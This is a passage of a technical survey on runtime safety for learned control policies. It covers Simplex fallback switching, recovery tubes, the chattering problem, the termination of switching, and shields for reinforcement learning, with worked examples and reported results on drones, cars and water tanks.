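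If the module starts with a permanently safe plan and its check is correct, then by induction it has such a plan at every step. The fallback controller can therefore be wrong without endangering the machine. The plan replaces the recoverable set, much as the fallback plan does in the method of Sinha and colleagues. A plan for a car might end at the roadside, and one for a group of aircraft might end with them flying in circles that don't cross.

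Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback controller consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance table designed for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, while the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass 1,600 feet apart instead of 5,342, and so changed their direct routes less.

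The main drawback is the computation needed during operation. For seven simple robots with 28 state variables in total, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took up to about 2 milliseconds. The aircraft model ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, one processor could simulate about seven seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft, but crossing the circle took almost two minutes. A real system would need parallel processors or a faster model. Until then, the stored plan would remain in force when a check was late, so performance would suffer but safety would not.

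The stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it can't correct for disturbances. In the robot tests, uncertainty about speed made the set of possible positions grow over time, which makes long plans harder to certify. A fault that arises after the check can also invalidate the plan, for example by halving the force behind every command.

### Contraction-based recoverability

A fallback controller that responds to errors can absorb small disturbances, and *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large those disturbances can be. Its fallback controller, the recovery mode, follows a reference trajectory, such as a cautious line around a racetrack. The paper requires the recovery mode to be contracting, meaning that any two nearby trajectories under it converge exponentially.

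Let *A* be the matrix that describes how a small change in the state alters the motion under the recovery mode. The designer looks for a positive definite matrix *M*, which may vary with state and time, and a rate γ > 0 such that

$$\dot M + A^{\mathsf T}M+MA \preceq -2\gamma M.$$

Here γ is a rate of convergence, not a discount factor. The condition ensures that the distance between neighbouring trajectories, measured by *M*, shrinks at rate γ or faster. In the drone example, *M* can be the matrix that defines the ellipse, and the condition holds with γ = 0.276 per second.

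The recovery tube contains all states within a distance *r* of the reference trajectory. Every state in the tube must be safe, and the recovery mode's commands there must be within the machine's limits. Let *L*(*t*) be the distance from the reference. If the switch happens at time τ anywhere inside the tube, then

$$L(t)\le e^{-\gamma(t-\tau)}L(\tau).$$

To prove this, Berrueta and colleagues draw the shortest path from the reference to the machine's state. The recovery mode carries every point of the path forward and shrinks each piece at rate γ. The new distance can't exceed the length of the shrunken path, so the machine approaches the reference and never leaves the tube.

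A second theorem covers disturbances and model errors that can increase the distance at a rate of at most *D*. At the edge of the tube, the recovery mode reduces the distance at a rate of at least γ*r*, so the machine stays inside if *D* ≤ γ*r*. The distance then settles at *D*/γ or less.

This gives the fallback controller an explicit allowance for faults. The drone's tube has *r* = 1.58, so γ*r* is 0.44, and the theorem covers a sideways push of up to 0.31 metres per second squared. Inside the tube the fallback controller never commands an acceleration above 1.22, so the same allowance covers the loss of a quarter of the drone's sideways thrust. It doesn't cover the loss of half, although the drone might survive that too. Wind counts against the same allowance, so a drone that has lost a quarter of its thrust has almost no margin left for gusts.

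### Choosing the moment to switch

The decision module predicts where the policy will take the machine over the next few seconds and finds the first moment the machine would leave the tube. A switch at any earlier moment is feasible, meaning it satisfies the conditions of the safety theorem. The search stops at the first exit even if the machine would later return, because the machine would have no guarantee while outside the tube.

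Among the feasible moments, the module looks for the one with the lowest cost. The cost is higher if the machine is far from the reference at the switch or if the commands would change abruptly, and lower if a brief period of recovery would bring the machine closer to the reference than continuing with the policy. To judge this last effect, Berrueta and colleagues use the quantity

$$\nabla V\cdot(F_{\text{rec}}-F_{\text{new}}),\qquad V=\tfrac12L^2,$$

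where the two *F* terms are the motions under the recovery mode and the policy. When it is negative, switching now would reduce the distance compared with waiting. A poor choice among feasible moments leads to a rougher handover but does not affect the guarantee.

The prediction can be wrong, so the module also checks the measured state repeatedly. The policy may continue for another interval *h* if

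$$E_{\max}-V-h\,\dot V-\tfrac12\,C\,h^2\ge 0,$$

where *E*max = *r*²/2 is the value of *V* at the edge of the tube, and *C* limits how fast the rate of change of *V* can itself change while the policy is in control. This is the counterpart of the extra 2.8 metres in the braking example. Berrueta and colleagues write that the policy needs no model. That is true after the switch, but the safety of the last step before it depends on *C*, just as the car's margin depended on the engine's greatest acceleration.

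### Drones and a racing car

Berrueta and colleagues first tested the method on 20 simulated flights of a quadrotor past an obstacle of uncertain size, in gusty wind. The normal mode followed a fast plan that assumed a radius of 0.30 metres, less than half the real radius. The recovery mode assumed the largest possible radius, 0.80 metres. For comparison, they ran two safety filters, which adjust the commands continuously instead of switching once.

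| Method | Flights that reached the goal | Average time | Average path | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Filter with a backup controller | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.4 m | 0.23 m |
| One switch to the recovery mode | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.3 m | 0.15 m |

The standard filter's failure shows little about filters in general, because it enforced a distance from the wrong obstacle, the one with a radius of 0.30 metres. The filter with a backup controller is a fairer comparison, since it had the same two modes and was given the largest possible obstacle size. Switching once was on average 22.5 percent faster than using that filter.

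Before the flights, the team verified the contraction conditions for every tube with interval arithmetic, dividing the states into more than 350,000 cells. The certified rate of convergence was only 0.14 per second, so the guaranteed bound on the distance takes five seconds to halve, nearly as long as the whole flight. Some gusts also exceeded the limit in the disturbance theorem. No drone left its tube, but only the experiments support its safety in those gusts. In seven flights the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching immediately kept it inside each time.

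The team then used the method on a full-scale racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. The car followed an aggressive line in normal mode and a conservative one in recovery mode. The tube allowed the car to be up to 1.41 metres from the conservative line, or to drift away from it at up to 0.82 metres per second. Both limits were smaller when the car was off the line and drifting further away. The car's two planners already predicted its path five seconds ahead, about ten times per second, and the decision module applied simplified formulas to those predictions.

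The module triggered eight recoveries in 30 minutes. In one, it predicted that the car would cross the switching threshold in 1.68 seconds and scheduled the switch after 0.75 seconds. The error is the sum of the distance in metres and the drift in metres per second. Its median fell from 0.38 just before the switch to 0.04 after recovery.

These recoveries show that the method can run in real time on a fast vehicle. They are weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, because nobody knows what would have happened without the switches. The guarantee for the car also assumes that the car's sideways motion depends only on its distance from the line and its drift. On a wet track, tyre grip matters too, and losing it affects both modes. Both normal modes in these tests followed planned trajectories, so the results do not show how often a learned policy would trigger a switch.

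### Guaranteed safety and optimized performance

Under the assumptions of these theorems, a feasible switch guarantees safety. Even the best switching time the module can find does not guarantee performance in the same way, because the cost it minimizes is not the return. In a two-variable example, Berrueta and colleagues calculated that the policy could safely keep control for 1.71 seconds, but the lowest-cost switch came at 0.70 seconds. The quadrotor's cost did not include flight time either, so its faster flights were a side effect.

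Performance also depends on the size of the certified set. For the same example, Berrueta and colleagues could calculate the largest set of states from which any controller could keep the system safe. Their initial tube covered about 40 percent of that set's area. They then enlarged the tube in small steps, keeping each change only if a check of the whole boundary succeeded, and reached 83 percent. A larger tube gives the policy more freedom, but the added return depends on which states the policy would visit if the fallback didn't intervene.

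Among these designs, the transparency theorem of Mehmood and colleagues comes closest to a performance guarantee. Under the theorem, the policy stays in control at every step if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. The complete system then has the same return as the policy alone. But the first condition is a safety property of the policy, and the architecture was meant to remove the need to prove such properties.

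Testing can replace that proof with a statistical estimate. A run without a switch is identical to a run of the policy alone. If switches occur in at most a fraction *p* of runs, and returns lie between 0 and *G*max, then

$$\mathbb E[G_{\text{system}}]\ge \mathbb E[G_{\text{policy}}]-p\,G_{\max}.$$

In the microgrid experiment, 100 runs of one configuration without a switch would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that *p* is below about 3 percent. The architecture would then reduce the return by at most 3 percent of the largest possible return. This holds only for conditions like those of the test. If a fault makes the policy drive the system toward the boundary on every run, *p* rises to 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any return. The return then depends on how well the fallback controller performs the task and on whether the policy regains control.

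## Returning control and avoiding needless switches

If a fallback controller never gives up control, even a brief intervention causes a permanent loss of reward. In the first Simplex designs, once the new controller had proposed an unrecoverable command, it stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This suited the original purpose of safe upgrades, because an engineer who has installed a bad update wants the old program back while looking for the mistake. But a delivery drone has no engineer on board to re-enable the new controller, so if the fallback lands the drone and keeps control, the parcel isn't delivered.

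Switching back to the policy doesn't have to weaken the safety proof. The induction argument for recoverable sets holds for any sequence of the two controllers, as long as the decision module checks each of the policy's commands first. However, a policy with unchanged weights gives the same command in the same state, so it may drive the machine to the boundary repeatedly. If the brakes are worn and the proof assumes good ones, each switch back also adds to the risk of reaching a state that the fallback controller can't handle.

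### Chattering

Suppose a policy raises the water in a tank by 1 centimetre per step, the fallback controller lowers it by 1 centimetre per step, and the level must not exceed 80 centimetres. At 80, the policy's command would raise the level to 81, so the fallback controller acts and the level falls to 79. The policy's next command raises it to 80, which is allowed, and then the fallback controller has to act again. The controllers alternate at every step. This is called chattering, and it wears out valves and motors and makes vehicles jerk.

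Chattering can occur when the same test decides both when the policy loses control and when it regains it. *SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, uses such a test. A recovery policy replaces any action whose predicted risk or uncertainty exceeds its threshold, and the main policy regains control once its proposed actions are back within both thresholds.

One remedy is hysteresis, a separate and stricter condition for returning control. If the policy regains control of the tank only at 70 centimetres, each controller acts for ten steps at a time. In general, if the score that triggers a switch changes by at most *L* per second and the two thresholds are *w* apart, at least *w*/*L* seconds pass between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a score that varies smoothly over a bounded set of states. If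 a faulty sensor's reading jumps, the score can still cross the gap between the thresholds in one step.

A designer can also set a minimum time between switches directly. This matters for stability as well as wear, because switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each one stabilizes it alone. Suppose the state consists of two errors, (*a*, *b*). Controller 1 changes them to (2*b*, 0) and controller 2 changes them to (0, 2*a*). Either one alone removes both errors within two steps. Alternating between them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), so the error doubles at every step.

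Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, calculate a sufficient minimum time. They assume that after *t* steps under any one controller, the size of the state is at most κρ*ᵗ* times its initial size, plus a constant for disturbances. Here κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth and ρ < 1 is the rate of decay. The state stays bounded if the system keeps each controller for at least τ steps, where

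$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

because κρ^τ is then less than 1. For κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the shortest such time is 11 steps. The resulting bound is loose, since it allows disturbances 52 times the effect they can have under a single controller in the long run. With a minimum of 20 steps, the factor is 5.7.

Nakamura and colleagues also bound performance. Their algorithm favours controllers that would have had a lower cost so far, and its expected total cost exceeds that of the best single controller by an amount that grows only with the square root of the run's length. Both results require every candidate to stabilize the machine, which nobody can assume of a learned policy. Keeping an untrusted policy in control for 11 steps would prevent the decision module from intervening and invalidate the Simplex proof. A Simplex design can therefore set an unconditional minimum time in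 control only for the fallback controller.

The return condition can also depend on how much is known about the learned controller. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), which covers linear systems with unknown dynamics, the fallback controller stays active until there is enough data to certify that the learned controller stabilizes the system.

### Proving that the switching ends

A car that alternates between two controllers may stay safe but never reach its destination. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) treat controllers as programs. They prove that if program α starts in a state that satisfies *P*, and assumption *A* holds throughout, then α finishes in a state that satisfies *Q*, and guarantee *G* holds throughout. For a car pulling over, *Q* could be that the car has stopped at a chosen place on the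 shoulder, and *G* that it hasn't collided with anything.

Endless switching would violate the claim that the program finishes. Eberhart and colleagues rule it out with a counter *c*:

1. The counter starts at 0 and increases by 1 whenever the fallback controller takes over.
2. The fallback controller may return control only while *c* ≤ *N*.
3. At takeover number *N* + 1, the counter exceeds *N*, so the fallback controller keeps control until it has finished.

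A run therefore contains at most *N* + 1 periods under each controller. The proof assumes that a run always finishes after a one-way switch from the main controller to the fallback. Each period is then finite, and so is the whole run. Each return must also occur in a state from which the main controller may safely start.

The second method uses a timer. The fallback controller may return control only after acting for at least ε seconds, and never after time *T*, so it returns control at most *T*/ε times, or 30 times if ε = 2 seconds and *T* = 60 seconds. Without the cutoff at *T*, the controllers could keep alternating every two seconds forever.

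Either limit can reduce performance. If a fault drives the policy to the boundary *N* times in the first minute, the fallback controller has to complete the rest of the journey. The proof also guarantees reaching a goal only if the fallback controller can reach it by itself.

In the case study, a car changes lanes to stop on the shoulder. One fallback controller guarantees that the car reaches the stopping place if the other cars keep a constant speed. If they don't, a second fallback controller only avoids collisions. The design returns control only when the safety margins are larger than those that triggered the switch. It has no counter, and the proof for the complete design covers safety but not termination.

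In simulation there were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place whenever the other cars kept their speed. In two runs, another car braked during the manoeuvre and the collision-avoiding controller took over. It later returned control to the first fallback controller, which merged ahead of a neighbouring car in one run and behind it in the other, and the car reached the stopping place both times. The main controller was a conventional planner, so these runs show the value of switching back but not how a learned policy would behave.

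### The Neural Simplex Architecture

In 2019, Phan and colleagues proposed two conditions for returning control to the policy. Under the first, control returns if a simulation of the policy over a number of steps triggers no further switch. Under the second, control returns once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. The second condition takes less computation but doesn't account for what the policy will do next.

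They used the distance condition for a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and with safety margins the fallback controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The policy regains control when every obstacle is at least

$$5\times0.8\times0.1+0.2+0.2+0.01=0.81\ \text{metres}$$

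away. The first term is the distance covered in five control steps at top speed, which ensures that no new switch is needed for at least four steps.

The architecture also retrains the policy while the fallback controller is in control. At each step the policy proposes a command, and a simulator calculates the state it would have led to. A command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set gets a reward of −20,000. Phan and colleagues chose not to train on the fallback controller's commands, because the policy might learn to imitate that controller's caution.

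An experiment with a simulated pendulum supports training on the rejected commands. When the training program replaced these commands with safe ones and trained policies only on the replacements, the policies proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Policies trained with the penalty never did, probably because their training included the commands to avoid.

The rover made 10,000 runs, and the fallback controller intervened in 456 of them. It was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 156 per affected run, and each step produced one update to the policy. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting positions:

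| | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

Retraining eventually worked well, and better than 3 million more steps of ordinary training. After 20,000 updates, however, the policy needed fewer interventions than before but had a lower return, partly because more runs timed out.

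The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The fallback controller can only stop the insulin, because it cannot remove an excessive dose. The team deliberately undertrained the policy. Before retraining, the policy proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but after retraining it never did. Average return rose from 824 to 2,402, but much of this gain came from longer runs, since the test ended a run at the first unrecoverable dose. Return per step rose by only about 26 percent, from 3.8 to 4.8.

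Neither result guarantees that retraining improves the policy. The simulator also had the same dynamics as the simulated machine, so a fault that changed the machine's dynamics would have made the retraining data wrong.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applies a related design to policies that learn on a physical robot. The policy acts within an inner part of the safe set. When the robot reaches the edge of that part, a fallback controller based on a physical model takes over and must bring the robot back inside within a limited period. Unlike Phan and colleagues, Mao and colleagues train the policy on the fallback controller's commands. These commands make up a larger share of each training batch when the robot is closer to its safety limits, and the rest comes from the policy's own experience.

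### Enlarging the recoverable set during operation

Some switches are unnecessary because the computed recoverable set is too small. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small set and enlarge it where the main controller needs to operate outside it.

In static verification, which takes place before deployment, a program computes all states that the machine can reach from a chosen starting region under the fallback controller. It stops when further steps add no new states. If none of these states is unsafe, they form the initial recoverable set.

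During operation, the main controller may propose a command that leads outside the recoverable set. The program takes a small box around the predicted state and follows it step by step under the fallback controller. If every trajectory avoids unsafe states and enters either the recoverable set or a region that it provably never leaves, the program adds the new states to the recoverable set and allows the command. If the proof fails, the program can look for a repair, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the recoverable set. If it finds none, the fallback controller acts.

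In the simplest example, a variable *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial set is [−1, 2]. The main controller's target is 4, and a proof extends the set to [−1, 4]. At 6, the fallback controller would fail, but moving *x* down for two steps returns it to the set. Two such repairs extend the set to [−1, 8], up to the safety limit.

The architecture must provably meet two kinds of requirement, whatever main controller it uses. One is ordinary safety, such as keeping the water level from ever exceeding 0.8 metres. The other is bounded liveness, which requires an event to happen within a fixed time. For instance, if the water falls below 0.12 metres, it must reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. Adding a clock to the state turns this into a safety requirement, because a missed deadline becomes an unsafe state. Bounded liveness can therefore guarantee a minimum of useful work, which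 ordinary safety cannot.

The method tries to maximize time under the main controller, but no theorem gives a lower bound for it. In one test with two connected water tanks, a main controller that kept adding water soon needed no more proofs, but the system switched rapidly between the controllers while the tanks were nearly full. Maderbacher and colleagues leave to future work a better rule for returning control.

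They also simulated a racing car on two Formula 1 circuits, with a conventional path-following controller as the main controller. In one test of 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the results depended on the size of the box used for each proof. The smallest box led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 interventions. A box four times as wide needed only 803 extensions, but more proofs failed and interventions rose to 268.

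Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes, and each later proof took less than a second. If a proof isn't ready in time, the fallback controller can act and the machine can use the result later. Repairs are too slow for this, since simulating ten laps with them took 4 hours on one circuit and 18 on the other. The car model changes speed instantly and has only 36 possible headings, so the proofs don't directly apply to a real car. Enlarging the set also lets the machine move closer to its limits, which leaves less margin for faults the model omits.

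### Several fallback controllers

A second fallback controller can also enlarge the recoverable set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use two versions of a path-following controller for a robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The version designed for 1 metre per second can recover from more states, but the one designed for 1.5 metres per second usually recovers sooner.

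The learned policy may act as long as at least one of the two could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the decision module may switch only to a version with a shorter maximum recovery time. There are finitely many versions, so these switches must end. The policy regains control when the robot is well inside an ellipse around the path, within which the fallback controller is stable. Jäger and colleagues argue that no minimum time between switches is needed there, because a single Lyapunov function decreases throughout the ellipse. That argument covers the fallback controller on paths of different curvature, but not the learned policy, under which the function may increase.

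To test the design, they reversed the steering commands of the main controller, which in these tests was also a path follower. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs. Having both versions available gave the main controller slightly more freedom, since the switch came at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 for the slower version alone and 0.39 for the faster one.

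The physical robot did much worse at short prediction times. The table combines tests on circles of three sizes. It gives the robot's largest distance from the path, then the number of interventions in which the robot broke the one-metre limit.

| Prediction time | Slower version | Faster version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m (10 of 16) | 9.46 m (9 of 20) | 10.82 m (8 of 12) |
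| 0.25 s | 1.69 m (13 of 24) | 2.31 m (14 of 18) | 1.96 m (9 of 16) |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m (0 of 41) | 0.94 m (0 of 45) | 1.11 m (3 of 43) |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m (0 of 25) | 0.68 m (0 of 21) | 0.58 m (0 of 24) |

The proof required predicting only one step ahead, but its equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead compensates for these omissions because the system switches earlier, and the team chose the prediction length by experiment. With a half-second prediction, only the combined design broke the limit, and it did so when the robot switched directly to the faster version. The larger set that gave the main controller more freedom also left less margin for errors in the model.

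The robot then followed an urban route, controlled by a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. It needed about one intervention per run, none longer than 1.05 seconds, and stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The team also varied the return threshold in simulation and found no systematic effect on the distance from the path. They did not report how the threshold affected the number of switches, which hysteresis is meant to reduce.

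### Why time under the policy is an imperfect measure

Many of these designs aim to keep the policy in control for as long as possible. Let *p* be the fraction of time under the policy, and let *r*ₚ and *r*_f be the average rewards per step under the policy and the fallback controller. The overall average is

$$p\,r_p+(1-p)\,r_f.$$

Increasing *p* raises the average reward only if the policy earns more than the fallback controller and each controller's own average stays the same. A faulty policy may not earn more, and in the water tank the averages change with the level at which control returns. Each controller acts half the time whether control returns at 79 centimetres or at 70, but if the reward is the water level, the average reward is 79.5 in the first case and 75 in the second.

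The measure is even less informative when success means completing a whole mission. If a car drives safely past a checkpoint it was supposed to visit, an ordinary Simplex design will not intervene. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a high-level command if the car would become unsafe, enter a restricted area, or no longer be able to visit its checkpoints and reach the goal within its remaining budget.

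They injected faulty commands into a driving simulator and ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Missions completed | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of safety and mission state | 73% | 5.4 |

The Simplex design intervened less often than the predictive monitor and completed fewer missions. But more interventions did not reliably help, as the results for the check of the current state show. The predictive monitor intervened 16.8 times per run and completed 52 percent of missions when it predicted one step ahead, compared with 5.2 interventions and 72 percent when it predicted four. In a smaller test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning completed 28 percent of missions on its own, 25 percent with the Simplex design and 75 percent with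 the predictive monitor.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 runs in which their method failed. The fallback controller intervened in every run but did not save the mission, and 24 of the runs included a driving safety failure. The monitor checks the proposed command but not the fallback action that replaces it, so that action can make the mission impossible to complete.

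## Shields and safety filters that correct single actions

A fallback controller usually stays in charge for many steps, during which the machine gains nothing from the learned policy. Shields and safety filters instead check every action the policy proposes, change it only if it would take the machine out of a safe set, and leave the next decision to the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields, which engineers compute from a finite model of the machine, from safety filters, which work directly with the machine's states, often continuous ones.

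### Solving a safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In one of their examples, a policy opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. A smaller version of this example is easy to solve by hand.

The small tank holds a whole number of litres. It is empty at 0 and overflows at 7, so the level must stay between 1 and 6. At each step, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres, and users draw off 0 or 1 litre. So the level rises by 0 to 2 litres when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least two steps.

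The engineer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. *G* means "at every step" and *X* means "at the next step":

$$\begin{aligned}
&G(0<\text{level}<7)\\
\wedge\;&G\big((\text{closed}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\big)\\
\wedge\;&G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow XX\,\text{closed}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

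The second line means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must still be open one step after that.

The engineer then builds a finite model. Which actions the rule permits depends partly on the valve's condition, so each state records the water level, whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it is free to change or locked for one more step. With six levels and four valve conditions, the model has 24 states.

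A program analyses this model as a game between two players. At each step the controller chooses a valve setting, then an opponent chooses any change in level that the model permits. The program works backwards from failure, marking a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, the opponent can cause a failure or reach a state already marked. It repeats this until it finds no new dangerous states.

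In the first round, it marks three states. If the valve is locked open at 5 or 6 litres, the opponent can add 2 litres and the tank overflows. If the valve is locked closed at 1 litre, the opponent can empty the tank. The second round finds nothing new, because from every other state the controller can avoid these three. The remaining 21 states are the winning region, and the shield permits every action that is sure to lead to one of them:

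| Valve, when free to change | 1 litre | 2 litres | 3 litres | 4 litres | 5 litres | 6 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | must open | either | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed |
| Open | stay open | stay open | either | either | must close | must close |

Opening the valve at 3 litres could let the level reach 7 litres after two steps, because the valve would have to stay open for the second step. The action might look harmless if only the first step is considered, since the level can't exceed 5 litres by then.

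The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' example holds 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. If the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that no policy can break the rule while the shield is active, even during training, as long as the machine behaves as the model permits. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent. Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current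 methods can handle billions of states, partly because the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination.

### Accepting a small risk

A safety game ignores how likely events are, so under a shield computed from one, a drone whose motor might fail could never take off. A shield computed from a probabilistic model can permit the flight.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. For every action *a* in state *s*, a model-checking program calculates *p*(*s*, *a*), the probability of a failure if the machine takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if

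$$\delta\, p(s,a)\le \min_{a'}p(s,a'),\qquad 0\le\delta\le1.$$

Suppose a drone can turn left, go straight or turn right, with failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 10 percent. With δ = 1, the shield permits only the left turn. With δ = 0.5, it also permits going straight, and with δ = 0.1 it permits all three. A lower δ gives the policy more actions to choose from but exposes the drone to more risk.

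The safest action always passes this test, so the policy always has an action available. However, the risk that the shield accepts varies from state to state. If the safest action has a 30 percent chance of failure, δ = 0.5 permits an action with a 60 percent chance. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has any risk.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an absolute threshold instead. The shield permits an action if the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next *h* steps is at most ε. In a demonstration, a drone must deliver a package among buildings, and the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course in each cell. With *h* = 20 and ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than a drone trained without a shield.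 It also learned faster and earned a higher reward at both of these settings than with ε = 0 or no shield.

Neither threshold limits the total risk of a run, because the risk of each action is calculated as if the safest choices will follow. Suppose a drone must repeatedly choose between a safe route and a shortcut with a 5 percent chance of a crash. With ε = 0.05, the shield permits the shortcut every time, since one shortcut followed by safe routes carries a risk of only 5 percent. A policy that takes 20 shortcuts has a 64 percent chance of crashing. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and considered assuming the worst later choices instead of the best, but such a shield can block too many actions, and in some states it may block all of them.

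In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can solve the problem completely. Suppose the risk limit is 50 percent, and a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B. Each room offers one safe action and one that causes a failure. A policy that chooses the unsafe action in only one room has a total risk of 50 percent and is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both rooms has a risk of 100 percent and is not.

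Suppose the robot is in room A and the policy proposes the dangerous action. Blocking it interferes with an acceptable policy. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the dangerous action in room B, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. The robot enters only one room in any run, so the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues construct an example like this for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, which is why the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can be both correct and minimally interfering.

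Heck and colleagues therefore give up some freedom to keep the guarantee. Their shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then considers the policy's past choices, each with the history that led to it, and permits a new one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still respects the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early can use up the allowance for a useful one later. The online version collects these choices while the machine is running but updates the shield only between runs. Heck and colleagues show that updating it during a run can make the system unsafe, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself.

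They tested this on a simulated drone delivery with a policy that ignored safety and a limit of 20 percent:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed extra risk allowed at each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| History-based, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| History-based, built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

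The shield that allowed a fixed extra risk at each step never intervened, so the system exceeded its limit. The history-based shields respected the limit and permitted two to three times as many actions as the strictest shield. Even the slowest shield in the timing tests handled about 700 decisions per second. The share of permitted actions does not measure return, though, since one blocked action may matter more than many permitted ones.

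### Shielding during training

A shield can also be active while the policy learns, which makes training safe and often faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a drone delivered packages while a second drone might try to hit it. Training with a shield caused no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time needed without one. The unshielded policy eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

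Jansen and colleagues measured the benefit of shielding in the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the win rate rose from 4 percent without a shield to 84 percent with one. In a large maze with four ghosts, neither version won a game, although the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. The shield checked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a warehouse simulation, the success rate was 16 percent without a shield, 31 percent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 percent with one at the nearest eight. The learning method used a few hand-chosen features instead of a deep network, so the size of these gains may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning.

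Shielding can also slow learning. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, overriding the policy's choice reduces exploration and breaks the link between an action and its reward. For example, the policy may choose to fly north while the shield sends the drone east. If the program then credits the reward to flying north, the policy learns something false about flying north. The article recommends crediting the reward to the action the drone carried out. A shield also prevents visits to unsafe states, even though such visits can help a policy learn its task.

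One way to avoid overriding the policy is to give it a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest another way, in which the policy ranks its preferred actions and the shield carries out the first safe one.

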